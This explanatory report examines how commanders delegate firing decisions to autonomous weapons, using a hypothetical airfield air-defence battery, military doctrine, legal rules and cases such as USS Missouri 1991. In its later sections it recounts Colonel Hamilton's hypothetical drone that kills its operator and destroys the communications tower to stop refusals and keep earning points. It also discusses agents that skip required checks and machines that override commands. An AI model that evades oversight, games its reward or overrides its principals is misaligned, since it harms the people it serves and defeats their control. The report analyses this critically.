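# How much discretion to give autonomous weapons, and how to tell discretion from action outside orders

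## What an autonomous weapon decides and how commanders delegate

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive (3000.09) that governs such weapons in the American forces. Governments have never agreed on a definition in international talks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, so much of the debate uses the American one. It covers some weapons that have been in service for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980. The Phalanx has an automatic mode in which it finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles, because a crew would often have only seconds to act.

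A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon delegates to it part of the decision about whether, when, and at what to fire, which a person would otherwise make. Discretion is the room an order leaves for that decision. Armies have given discretion to human subordinates for centuries and have established terms for doing so. How far those terms apply to a machine depends on what the machine does during an engagement, which is one use of force, from the choice of a target to the end of the attack on it.

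### An airfield at night

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence battery guards an airfield against small attack drones during a four-hour night watch. Crewed aircraft come and go through a corridor beside the airfield. The battery's weapon has two modes. In one, an operator at a console chooses each drone to fire at. In the other, the weapon chooses while the operator watches and can halt it. The commander has put the battery on "weapons tight", an air-defence order that permits fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.

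The drones cross the last 2 km at 50 metres per second, which takes 40 seconds. A drone comes 500 metres closer during every ten seconds of checking, asking or waiting. Its final run takes up about 0.3 per cent of the four-hour watch, and the operator spends nearly all of the watch looking at birds, returning aircraft and empty sky.

### One engagement, step by step

Before there is a target, a radar or camera detects an object and starts a track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is heading.

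Someone or something must then *identify* the track, and identification is a matter of degree. An early U.S. Army manual for the Patriot air-defence missile lists six labels a battery can give a track: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. In the airfield example, fifty metres per second is 180 km/h, and many helicopters and light aeroplanes also fly at that speed, so speed alone will not distinguish a drone from an aircraft whose pilot has a dead radio.

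The battery next chooses which track to attack, which military writers call target *selection*. If several drones arrive together, it also has to rank them. It then *fires*, which involves picking the moment, launching and, in the Patriot's case, guiding the missile and arming a fuse that sets off the warhead close to the target.

Sometimes a weapon should break off an engagement, for example when the drone turns away or a helicopter crosses the line of fire. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended must end it or get further input from the operator.

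Last, the battery *assesses* the result and records it. If the assessment shows that a drone survived the first shot, the battery returns immediately to selection, because the drone is still approaching and fewer of the 40 seconds remain.

The Department of Defense distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the targets. Its glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still, on its own, find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target.

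An operator may select a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks as one target group, but a general class, or a model of tank or aircraft, does not qualify. Suppose five drones approach from the north. An operator who marks those five as one raid and leaves the weapon to time each shot is using a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person looked at those particular drones before the firing began. If the operator had instead set the weapon earlier to attack any drone of that model until the end of the watch, it would be an autonomous weapon, even if the same five drones arrived and it fired the same five shots.

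### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses looser labels, which the Congressional Research Service matches to the directive's categories. With a human *in* the loop, the operator selects the targets and the weapon is semi-autonomous. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects the targets, and the operator monitors it and can stop it, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without anyone needing to monitor it.

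The Department of Defense counts an operator-supervised weapon as one kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon with a stop button can still be autonomous. To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let its operator end an engagement before damage reaches an unacceptable level, which a stop button alone does not guarantee. At the airfield, the operator would have to notice the error, decide and act in whatever remains of the 40 seconds after the weapon has made its choice.

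Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous also depends partly on how people use it. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when a seeker in the nose switches on and finds something in its field of view. The Department classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in view at that moment. If a crew fires the same missile into airspace that holds both a drone and a helicopter, the seeker may determine which one the missile attacks.

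Officials use these terms more loosely than the glossary defines them. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which roughly means a human on the loop. Yet a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, depending on which decisions count as critical, and this ambiguity limits the loop's usefulness as a measure.

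The definitions may soon change. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had already ordered an update in June, due within 90 days, but no new text appears to have come out by early October. Past revision changed little on this point. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it was new, had "a human operator" where the 2023 text has "an operator". Since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, dropping "human" seems to change nothing.

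British military doctrine of the 2010s set a far more demanding test. A system counted as "autonomous" only if it could understand higher-level intent and direction, and then choose among several courses of action to bring about the result its commander wanted. A machine that followed fixed rules to a predictable outcome was "automated". The airfield weapon is not autonomous by that standard, even when it chooses every target, and it is hard to think of a weapon of that decade that would have been. A government that applied the British test could truthfully deny having any autonomous weapons while operating guns that the Pentagon would have classed as autonomous.

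The American test is much easier to apply, because one only has to check whether an operator selects the targets between activation and firing. But it covers some crude devices (the Department found it necessary to exclude mines by name) and doesn't measure how well the weapon's choices serve the commander. The British test does address how well those choices serve the commander, but there is no agreed way to establish that a machine understands an intention. British policy has since shifted its focus from the machine to the people around it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, gives the current British standard, from November 2024, as "appropriate human oversight".

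### How armies ration judgement among people

Armies let soldiers fire without asking permission for every shot, but they use several instruments to limit when soldiers may decide alone.

Rules of engagement are a military's directives on when, where, how and against whom its members may use force, whether they are starting a fight or continuing one. In a US theatre of operations, the joint force commander, who leads units from all the services, approves the rules for everyone taking part. The rules set the conditions for an engagement in advance, so an air-defence commander can keep control of the battle without having to decide about each missile.

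Permission to fire is also divided into separate powers. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in an older publication on air and missile defence, distinguish identification, commitment and engagement authorities. One officer may have the power to declare a track hostile, another to order a unit to aim at it and stand ready, and a third to let that unit fire. A commander holds this last power, engagement authority, and can delegate it within limits. An autonomous weapon at the airfield would exercise all three powers in a second or two. A commander who delegates only "the decision to fire" may not have noticed that they also delegated the decision to call something hostile.

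The U.S. Army likewise controls its air-defence fires through the joint commander's directives and delegated authorities, and it divides control measures into positive and procedural. Under positive control, somebody directs the engagement using live information. Procedural control relies on routes, heights and times arranged beforehand. The corridor beside the airfield is a procedural measure. The battery has reason to think that an aircraft keeping to the corridor is friendly. An aircraft that strays loses that protection, but straying does not make it an enemy.

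The quickest way for a commander to delegate is through the weapons control status, a single setting that fixes how readily a crew may fire. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay on autonomous weapons in The American Mind, defines the three settings. Under *hold*, a crew fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under *tight*, it may also fire at targets positively identified as hostile. Under *free*, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Tight and free differ mostly in whether a crew may fire at unknown tracks.

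| Status | Identified as hostile | Unknown | Identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Only in self-defence or on a specific order | Only in self-defence or on a specific order | No |
| Tight | Yes | Only in self-defence | No |
| Free | Yes | Yes | No |

Read literally, "weapons free" permits fire even at what the Patriot manual calls an "assumed friend", because nobody has positively identified it as friendly. Commanders choose the weapons control status to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and two units under one commander may have different settings on the same night.

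*Machines Under Command* proposes bringing autonomous weapons under this scheme. Over open water in a declared war zone, where nearly every large vessel is a warship, a commander could set them to tight or free. In a crowded city they would stay on hold, and a human would authorise each engagement. The proposal is attractive because whoever sets a weapon's status is accountable for that decision.

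A weapons control status sets how sure a crew must be before firing, but not what counts as being sure. Human crews decide that using their training and experience, and by arguing with one another about an odd track. For a machine, someone has to specify in advance what evidence amounts to positive identification.

The U.S. Air Force treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, and leaves it to other instructions whether that right extends to defending others. Weapons hold therefore does not by itself mean that a human approves every shot. If the self-defence exception passes to the machine along with the status, an autonomous weapon on hold could still fire without an order to do so. Because the gun has no life to lose, the order would have to specify whether "self" covers the gun, the crew in the shelter next to it or the aircraft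 parked behind it.

All of these instruments impose restrictions, whereas mission command starts from a purpose. The commander states that purpose and a desired end state, together known as the commander's intent, and leaves subordinates to work out the method. When the plan no longer fits the situation, subordinates are to serve the intent. Mission command grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and most Western armies now teach some form of it.

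If a drone positively identified as hostile passes over a row of fuelled aircraft at the airfield, weapons tight permits the crew to fire. A crew that knows its job is to keep those aircraft fit to fly might wait two seconds, until the drone has travelled another 100 metres and the wreckage will land on grass. The crew can make this choice without an order to delay, and the rules of engagement need not mention it.

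Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the commander's purpose well enough to act on it. A machine that met the old British definition could, in principle, be such a subordinate. The American definition covers machines that do not understand purpose at all. For these, the commander has to express more of the intent as stated limits on the area, time, target types and conditions in which the weapon may use its discretion.

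### The order for the watch

The airfield order is only to defend against small attack drones for four hours, on weapons tight, with a corridor for crewed aircraft alongside. If the operator selects each drone, the weapon decides little beyond the timing of the shot and the guidance. In the other mode, the same order leaves it much more to decide. It must judge whether the evidence on a track amounts to positive identification, and which of several drones to attack first. It must also decide whether to wait for a better look while the drone comes 50 metres closer every second. If an aircraft strays out of the corridor, the weapon must judge whether it is far enough away to continue the attack.

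Before the watch begins, the commander must decide how much of this discretion to give the weapon, which acts and failures to act fall outside it, and how to tell, within those 40 seconds or the next morning, whether the weapon has gone outside it.

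## When a machine's action counts as disobedience

Suppose the battery at the airfield shoots down a returning helicopter. The commander cannot tell from the wreckage whether the weapon disobeyed. It may have mistaken the helicopter for a drone, followed an order that the commander had since cancelled, or fired because a part broke. It may also have labelled the helicopter "unknown" and fired anyway, although its setting forbade firing at unknown tracks. Only the last case is disobedience in the sense used here, and each case needs a different repair.

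### Four things to compare

To tell such cases apart, it helps to compare the order the commander sent, the order the weapon received, the machine's picture and the real situation. The machine's picture is what the weapon has sensed and inferred, rightly or wrongly. This comparison is this report's own tool, not military doctrine, and a lawyer or an engineer might classify some cases differently.

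An *unsanctioned action* is any act or failure to act outside the orders given, whatever its cause. *Disobedience* is an unsanctioned action that breaks an order the weapon received, judged by the weapon's own information about the situation. The *order in force* is the latest valid order the weapon has received, which may differ from the latest order the commander sent.

| Case | At the airfield | Where the mismatch lies | Verdict |
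|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and sound shot | On weapons tight, the battery identifies an attack drone as hostile and shoots it down over empty grass | Nowhere | Obedience |
| Permitted shot that defeats the intent | The battery shoots down a hostile drone above a row of fuelled aircraft, and the wreckage sets them alight | Between the order's wording and its purpose | Within orders; the order was incomplete |
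| Shot permitted on the machine's picture but wrong in fact | The battery identifies a helicopter with a dead radio as a hostile drone and fires | Between the machine's picture and the real situation | Unsanctioned: a mistake |
| Shot after a change of order that never arrived | The commander changes tight to hold, jamming blocks the message, and the battery fires at a hostile drone | Between the order sent and the order received | Unsanctioned: a communication failure |
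| Mechanical fault or enemy interference | A broken part sets the gun off, or an intruder takes over its controls | Between what the weapon's own control process commanded and what the gun did | Unsanctioned: a fault or sabotage |
| Shot that breaks a received order | On weapons tight, the battery labels a track "unknown", detects no threat to itself and fires | Between the order received and the action | Disobedience |
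| Failure or refusal to fire | A hostile drone flies in and the battery stays silent | Depends on the cause | Disobedience only if a received order required fire and the weapon could have fired |

Most disobedience is also unsanctioned, but a lost message can create an exception. If the commander changes a battery's status from tight to free and the message never arrives, the battery is still on tight and has no permission to fire at an unknown track. If it fires anyway, it disobeys, even though the commander's latest order happens to allow the shot. An investigator who looked only at the commander's outgoing messages would find nothing wrong.

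### Permitted shots that go wrong

If burning wreckage falls on the fuelled aircraft, a human gunner might well deserve criticism for disobeying the spirit of the orders, but that criticism is harder to apply to a weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on Australian doctrine, which treats "disciplined initiative" as a duty and the commander's intent as essential to mission command. A gunner who sets the aircraft alight merely because weapons tight permitted the shot has failed in that duty.

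The battery has received no order about parked aircraft, so the shot doesn't disobey one. Hepworth and colleagues assess whether machines can meet each principle of mission command. For several principles their answer is "Yes and No", because it depends on what the machine can do and on its role alongside the people in the command.

In the 1960s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing about judges, used military examples to distinguish two kinds of discretion. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion only in a weak sense. He has to use judgement, but the order sets a standard, so he can choose wrongly. If the order is to take any five men, he has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for the choice.

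At the airfield, the battery uses weak discretion to decide whether a track is "positively identified as hostile", a standard it can apply well or badly. If five identified drones arrive together and the order doesn't specify which to attack first, the battery has strong discretion over the sequence, so its choice of sequence cannot be disobedience.

Dworkin thought that a choice made with strong discretion could still be criticised. A sergeant who is free to take any five men can still choose stupidly. Likewise, the order left the timing of the shot open, and the battery chose badly by firing when the target was above the fuelled aircraft. If the commander had added "do not fire while the target is above parked aircraft", the same shot would have been disobedient.

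Dworkin also said that officials have weak discretion when nobody can review or reverse their decisions. Nobody can reverse a shot, and the operator of a battery that chooses its own targets may have too little time to check its choices before it fires. The battery may therefore have this kind of discretion over identifying targets, even if the commander never meant to grant it.

### Mistakes, lost orders and faults

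The mistaken shot at the helicopter falls outside the battery's orders, which cover only attack drones. Yet the battery applied those orders correctly to its sensor data, which raises the question of whether the shot counts as disobedience. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 raise the same question.

Whether a machine disobeyed can depend on how the order was worded. If the commander had permitted fire at any track that passed a particular identification test, a helicopter that passed would have been a permitted target, and whoever chose the test would have made the error.

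If a weapon's obedience is judged by its own picture of its targets, poor sensors make disobedience rarer. A battery that labelled every bird and helicopter "hostile" could fire at all of them on weapons tight without ever disobeying. A low count of disobedient acts therefore means very little unless mistakes are counted too, and the mistakes may be the greater danger to people flying near the airfield.

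Even when the radio works, the order a machine receives can differ from the one sent. If a commander orders a battery to stop firing at 02:00 local time and its software stores 02:00 in another time zone, the battery may keep firing for hours after the deadline. Those shots are unsanctioned, but the cause is a failure to convey the order. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, notes that a machine with no autonomy can look rebellious to an onlooker when it misinterprets an instruction.

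Enemy interference can affect any part of the comparison. Jamming stops an order from reaching the weapon, and a decoy corrupts the machine's picture of its surroundings. A forged message gives the weapon an order that no commander sent, which is why the order in force has to be the latest *valid* one. A battery that acts on a forged order has failed to authenticate the sender. An intruder who controls the gun directly bypasses the weapon's target selection.

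Software makes the boundary between a fault and disobedience harder to draw. If a part snaps and sets off the gun, that is a fault, because the weapon's control process never commanded the shot. But suppose a programming error makes that process treat "unknown" as "hostile" whenever more than four tracks are present. The battery has the right order and its picture correctly lists the track as unknown, but the control process still commands the shot. Under the definition this is disobedience, although an engineer would call it a bug.

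Both descriptions are right. The engineer's word describes the cause, while the definition lets a commander classify the act from the order, the picture and the shot before anyone has found the cause. The commander then knows that the stated limit failed, which is reason enough to stop relying on it.

### Broken orders with good results

A machine that acts against its instructions has disobeyed, even if the result is good. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in the logs of AI agents, gives an example from ordinary software. A language model is instructed to use a calculator tool but does the sum itself in its written answer. If the sum is right, the shortcut may look like a feature because it saves time.

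The battery could take a similar shortcut. Suppose its order requires a camera to confirm every radar identification, but it fires on the radar alone and hits a real attack drone several seconds earlier than it otherwise would have. The commander required the camera because the radar is sometimes wrong, and the successful shot is evidence that the battery may skip the check on those occasions too.

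*Willful Disobedience* asks how designers should separate commands an agent must obey from advisory instructions, and suggests more finely structured policies to mark the difference. Military orders need the same distinction, since a battery told to "use the camera where possible" has some discretion to fire early without it, while "do not fire without the camera" forbids this. If the wording is unclear, investigators may be unable to say whether the battery disobeyed, even with good records.

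### When the weapon does not fire

Weapons tight permits a battery to fire but does not require it to. A battery that lets a drone pass has disobeyed only if another order, such as "engage every identified attack drone that crosses the inner boundary", required it to shoot. Commanders who treat the control status as the whole order may never have ordered the weapon to defend anything.

When an order requires a weapon to fire and it doesn't, the cause matters. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, prefer the word "non-compliance". They separate malfunctions and operating errors from deliberate refusals, and note that a machine may try to carry out a task, fail, and be unable to explain why. An operator with only 40 seconds may not be able to tell a jammed gun from a refusal.

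The same paper describes five tests, devised by the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, that a robot can apply before it adopts a goal. They suit the silent battery quite well:

- *Knowledge:* does the machine know how to do the task? The battery may have no procedure for a drone that hovers.
- *Capacity:* is it physically able to do the task now? It may have run out of ammunition.
- *Priority and timing:* can it do the task at this moment? It may be in the middle of firing at another drone.
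- *Role and obligation:* is the task its job? Another battery may have responsibility for that sector.
- *Permissibility:* would the task break a rule? The drone may have entered the corridor that crewed aircraft use.

A battery that doesn't fire because it lacks the procedure or the ammunition has failed but not disobeyed. In the other three cases, whether it disobeyed depends on the orders it received. If the commander gave the sector to another battery or forbade fire into the corridor, the battery obeyed by not firing. If it ranked a distant drone above a near one when its order required the opposite, it disobeyed. A refusal is also disobedience when the weapon could have fired and no order it received supports the refusal. Refusing might still have led to the better outcome, and whether a commander should ever allow a weapon to refuse is a separate question.

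### The dispute over the word

Researchers had been arguing about disobedient machines for years before these cases, mostly with household robots and guide dogs in mind. The broadest usage comes from Aha and Coman (2017), who wrote of "rebel agents", AI systems that can object to or reject goals others assign them, or challenge other agents' attitudes and behaviour. Mirsky and Stone (2021) point out in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* that the term also covers unintentional disobedience, including cases where a robot misunderstands a command. That may suit a survey of robot behaviour, but a commander who used the term this way would group a weapon that received a garbled radio message with one that ignored a clear order.

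In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) argue for a much narrower use of "disobedience". They call it potentially hazardous to conflate true disobedience, which presupposes some understanding of the instruction, with behaviour that merely fails to conform.

Whether the airfield battery can disobey depends on how much understanding "some" requires. The battery stores its control status as a value and compares each track's label with it. It can disobey if that is enough, but not if understanding means grasping what the order is for. In that case, probably no weapon of the American kind needs to be able to disobey.

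The demanding version, however, would also rule out obedience. If only a machine that can obey can disobey, a battery that cannot disobey cannot obey either. Commanders would have to stop saying that weapons obey orders, which they will not do. They would also still need a name for a shot that a machine fires against an order it has received, based on its own assessment of the situation. Since everyone accepts a loose sense of "obey", it seems fair to use "disobey" just as loosely.

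Arnold and colleagues are right that "the gun disobeyed" can sound as if the gun were to blame, and that it draws attention away from the people who built it, tested it and switched it on. As defined here, disobedience means only that a weapon holding a valid order acted against it, with no implication of blame or intention. The inquiry into those people's conduct starts from that finding.

Another possible test is intention. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm, and counts a violation as unintentional when the agent did not know that the norm applied. The paper does not treat all disobedience as wrong. For example, a driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency has disobeyed, but under the paper's scheme the authority that set the speed limit waives the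 penalty.

The requirement of intention is hard to apply to a weapon that has no intentions, but two other parts of their account apply well. One is their distinction between norms, which an agent can violate, and constraints, which prevent an action. If a steel stop keeps the barrel from pointing at the corridor, the battery cannot disobey that limit, although the stop could break. Disobedience is possible if the limit is a software rule that the firing program consults and may weigh against other things.

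Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues also give a useful list of excuses for a violation, taken from earlier work. An agent may have lacked knowledge, as when the battery at the airfield mistook a helicopter for a drone or never received the change to hold. It may have lacked the ability to comply, as when the battery's firing mechanism was broken. It may have faced conflicting norms. There may also have been doubt about what the norm covered, as in a dispute over whether a blurred camera image amounts to positive identification. The list also includes "everyone does it", which no commander should accept from a battery.

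### Useful disobedience

Mirsky, by contrast, argues that some disobedience makes a machine a better teammate. The model is the guide dog that refuses to step into the road when its handler says "go" and a car is coming. Mirsky and the computer scientist Peter Stone broke such behaviour into five steps. If an operator at the airfield orders the gun to fire at a track that then turns into the aircraft corridor, the steps might run as follows.

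1. *Global objectives.* The machine holds standing goals, such as keeping friendly aircraft safe.
2. *Local objectives.* It works out what the operator wants at the moment, which is to stop that track.
3. *Plan recognition.* It infers how the operator means to achieve this and why, presumably to protect the runway from a drone.
4. *Consistency check.* It compares the inferred plan with both sets of objectives and finds a conflict, because whatever is in the corridor may be a crewed aircraft.
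5. *Mediation.* It suggests another plan, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

The third step requires a theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person is thinking. A simple interlock works without one, because its software compares the track's position with the stored edges of the corridor and blocks the shot. The operator sees the same refusal in either case.

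Mirsky argues that a machine can disobey even when its developers programmed the refusal, which some people deny. On this view, disobedience concerns the machine's relation to its user, and the user is refused whatever the reason. This works well enough for a household robot with one owner, but a weapon has a whole chain of people above it. When the interlock overrules the operator, it may be applying a limit that the commander set before the watch. In that case the battery has obeyed the commander, and the operator has given an order outside the limits.

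Much apparently useful disobedience turns out to be obedience to standing orders. Scheutz, one of the three who treat understanding as a condition of disobedience, wrote in an essay for *Time* that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey". He was writing about robots that check an instruction against laws and moral norms before carrying it out. Both camps therefore want a machine that checks a command against more lasting rules, and they disagree partly about what to call the result.

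Disagreement remains over overrides that no standing order supports. Mirsky defines autonomy levels from 0 to 5 and describes a form of disobedience for each. The airfield weapon in its self-selecting mode is closest to level 4, which is full autonomy under constraints that a human can override. At that level, disobedience means breaking the constraints. Mirsky's example is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire.

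The battery would be disobeying in this way if it fired into the forbidden corridor because it had calculated that the drone there would otherwise hit the fuelled aircraft. A guide dog that stays on the kerb prevents an action, and its handler usually loses only a few seconds if the dog is wrong, whereas the battery would add a shot that the commander had ruled out and may kill a pilot if it is wrong. The case for useful disobedience is much stronger for holding fire than for opening it, although holding fire can also lead to deaths when the drone is real.

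Mirsky might not object, since the paper describes disobedience at level 4 and above as needing deliberation that current technology cannot supply. It recommends starting with fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, before moving to areas like law enforcement. It also calls for clearly defined boundaries and for human designers to keep ultimate control. A battery that must tell friends from enemies at night is far from a cooperative setting.

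### USS *Missouri*, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* hit the battleship USS *Missouri* with rounds from its Phalanx gun. The gun was in automatic mode and fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that the *Missouri* had released to confuse incoming missiles. Accounts agree on these events but differ on nearly every other important detail.

GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a US Defense Department account, states that "for some reason" the Phalanx "malfunctioned" and fired a quick burst during an Iraqi missile attack in which HMS *Gloucester* shot down a Silkworm anti-ship missile. The *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. One went through thin metal and a guest berth, and nobody was hurt.

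TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two missile alarms that day. During the real attack, shortly before five in the morning, the *Jarrett* was out of range and its Phalanx did not fire. In the afternoon, after the *Gloucester* had left, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and warned of a missile. The *Missouri* released chaff, which fell between the two American ships. The *Jarrett*'s gun, already set to engage automatically, locked on and fired, and TWZ mentions no malfunction.

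If TWZ's account is right, this was most likely a shot that the order permitted based on the machine's radar data but that was wrong in fact. The crew had put the gun in a mode that let it fire at incoming missiles, and chaff is designed to create false targets on radar. The gun could have hit the *Missouri* without mistaking it for a target, because the ship was in the way of rounds meant for the chaff cloud. If "malfunctioned" in GulfLINK means that a component failed, the case is a mechanical fault. But people also use that word for any unwelcome result, and GulfLINK names no failed part.

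The gun's track data could help establish which account is right by showing whether the system had classified the cloud as a missile before it fired. Neither account mentions an order to the gun that the burst violated, so there is no basis for calling it disobedience. The US directive's term "unintended engagement" fits both accounts, because nobody meant to hit the *Missouri*.

### Lohatla, 2007

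In October 2007 a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded more than a dozen others during an exercise at the army's Lohatla training ground. The gun could work with computerised fire control, so early press stories raised the possibility of a software error, and some headlines called it a robot. People still cite the accident in arguments about autonomous weapons.

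The military's inquiry into the Lohatla shooting blamed a mechanical failure, and press accounts of its findings mention a small sheared pin. If the inquiry was right, the gun did not select the soldiers as targets, and neither a better identification system nor a more carefully worded order would have protected them. A sounder mechanism might have, as might keeping everyone out of the gun's possible arc of fire.

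If software had been at fault, as was suspected early on, whether its action counted as disobedience would have depended on what it did. A false track that made the soldiers' position look like a target would have been an error in how the machine represented its surroundings. It would have been disobedience if the software had issued a command to fire in a direction that a stored limit prohibited. An investigator could not tell which had happened from the number of dead, because it would be the same in both cases.

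### Colonel Hamilton's drone, 2023

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that attacked its own operator. In his account, the drone was trained to earn points by destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. The operator sometimes refused, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When further training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send refusals.

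News outlets reported this as a simulation the Air Force had run. The Air Force denied it, and Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. Because no real or simulated drone did this, the story is not evidence about how often weapons disobey, but it can still be used to test a definition of disobedience.

In the story, the drone had orders to attack missile sites after approval. It attacked its operator, who was not a missile site according to the drone's own information, and it had no approval. The attack was therefore disobedience, whether or not the drone resented anybody. This holds even if its training rewarded the attack, because the points were part of how the designers shaped the drone's behaviour, while the order came from the operator. The conflict between the points and the order explains why the drone disobeyed, and it means the designers'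 work needs correcting.

A rule that judges a weapon by the latest order it received excuses the battery whose orders the enemy has jammed, but it does not excuse the drone in Hamilton's story, even though no refusals can reach the drone once the tower has fallen. Nobody approved the attack on the tower, so the drone had already disobeyed when it cut the link. Every strike also needed an approval, so without an answer from the operator the drone had no permission to strike.

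When the weapon at the airfield selects its own targets, it may fire unless the operator halts it, so silence permits firing instead of forbidding it. The weapon therefore still has permission to fire after the link is cut, whether the enemy or the weapon itself cut it. If the commander wants the firing to stop when the link is lost, the order has to include that condition before the watch begins.

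## What law and military policy require before firing decisions are delegated

The airfield commander's order for the watch must comply with the law of armed conflict, which restricts what anyone may attack and how, whichever country owns the battery. Each government also adds its own policies. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, but the existing rules determine much of what a commander has to know before switching one on.

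### The law on attacks

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia and the United Kingdom are parties to it. The United States and Israel are not, though the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The Protocol places duties of care on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise treats the rules on attacks as binding people, not weapons. A commander who delegates the firing decision to a machine therefore keeps the legal duties attached to that decision.

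Those duties are harder to meet in advance. A gunner can apply the rules to the one drone he or she is looking at, but the commander has to apply them at the start of the watch to everything that might fly past in the next four hours.

The rule of distinction permits attacks only on military objectives. Attack drones are military objectives, so the commander needs to know whether the objects the battery will treat as attack drones really are. That depends on the surroundings as much as on the sensors. If the battery mislabels one light aeroplane in 1,000 as a drone, the error may never matter in airspace closed to civil traffic. But if a flying club sends 20 aeroplanes past during every watch, the battery will mislabel one about every 50 watches.

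The rule of distinction protects civilians, and the Protocol defines attacks as violence against the adversary. If the battery mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone, it may therefore kill the crew without breaching this rule. The law mostly leaves the protection of friendly crews to rules of engagement and national policy.

When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither presumption sets a numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that only substantial doubt counts, and that the presumption about persons does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Pentagon lawyers used to deny that customary law included any such presumption. In 2023 they revised the manual, and US commanders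 must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

A human crew can leave "doubt" vague and argue about each track, but someone has to turn it into a test that the battery can apply. The weapons control status "weapons free" permits fire at unknown tracks, which is consistent with the presumption only if something else, such as a closed airspace, makes it unlikely that an unknown track is civilian.

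The Protocol's detailed rules mostly concern civilians on land. It requires forces operating in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, and customary rules of air warfare add further requirements. The law protects both the pilot of a stray light aeroplane and a family living below, but through partly different rules.

An attack on a lawful target still breaks the rule of proportionality if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose a drone is flying towards a row of houses at 50 metres per second and a height of 100 metres. If the battery disables it, the wreckage will fall for about 4.5 seconds and could travel up to about 225 metres further, though air resistance would shorten that distance. To keep wreckage off the houses, a commander would have to forbid the battery from firing once the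 drone is within about 225 metres of them.

Proportionality does not demand that much. A broken roof is hardly excessive if the drone would otherwise have hit a barracks where fifty soldiers were asleep. The battery can store the position of the houses, but it has no way of knowing how many soldiers are in the barracks tonight, or that the families moved to a shelter at midnight. The commander has to do the weighing beforehand, for the worst case the order allows, and do it again when the facts change. (The fuelled aircraft on the apron don't enter into this calculation, because they are the commander's own military property.)

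Article 57 of the Protocol adds precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances. At the airfield, that depends largely on time. A drone covers only 250 metres of the last 2 km during a five-second camera check, so it would be hard to argue that the check is not feasible. If an operator needs eight seconds to select a drone, one person can deal with five drones in the 40 seconds. Human selection is therefore practicable, and probably the better precaution, against a single drone, but a commander who insisted on it when twenty arrived together would let fifteen through.

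Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty is the hardest to reconcile with delegation because, if nobody is watching, it is unclear to whom either fact would become apparent.

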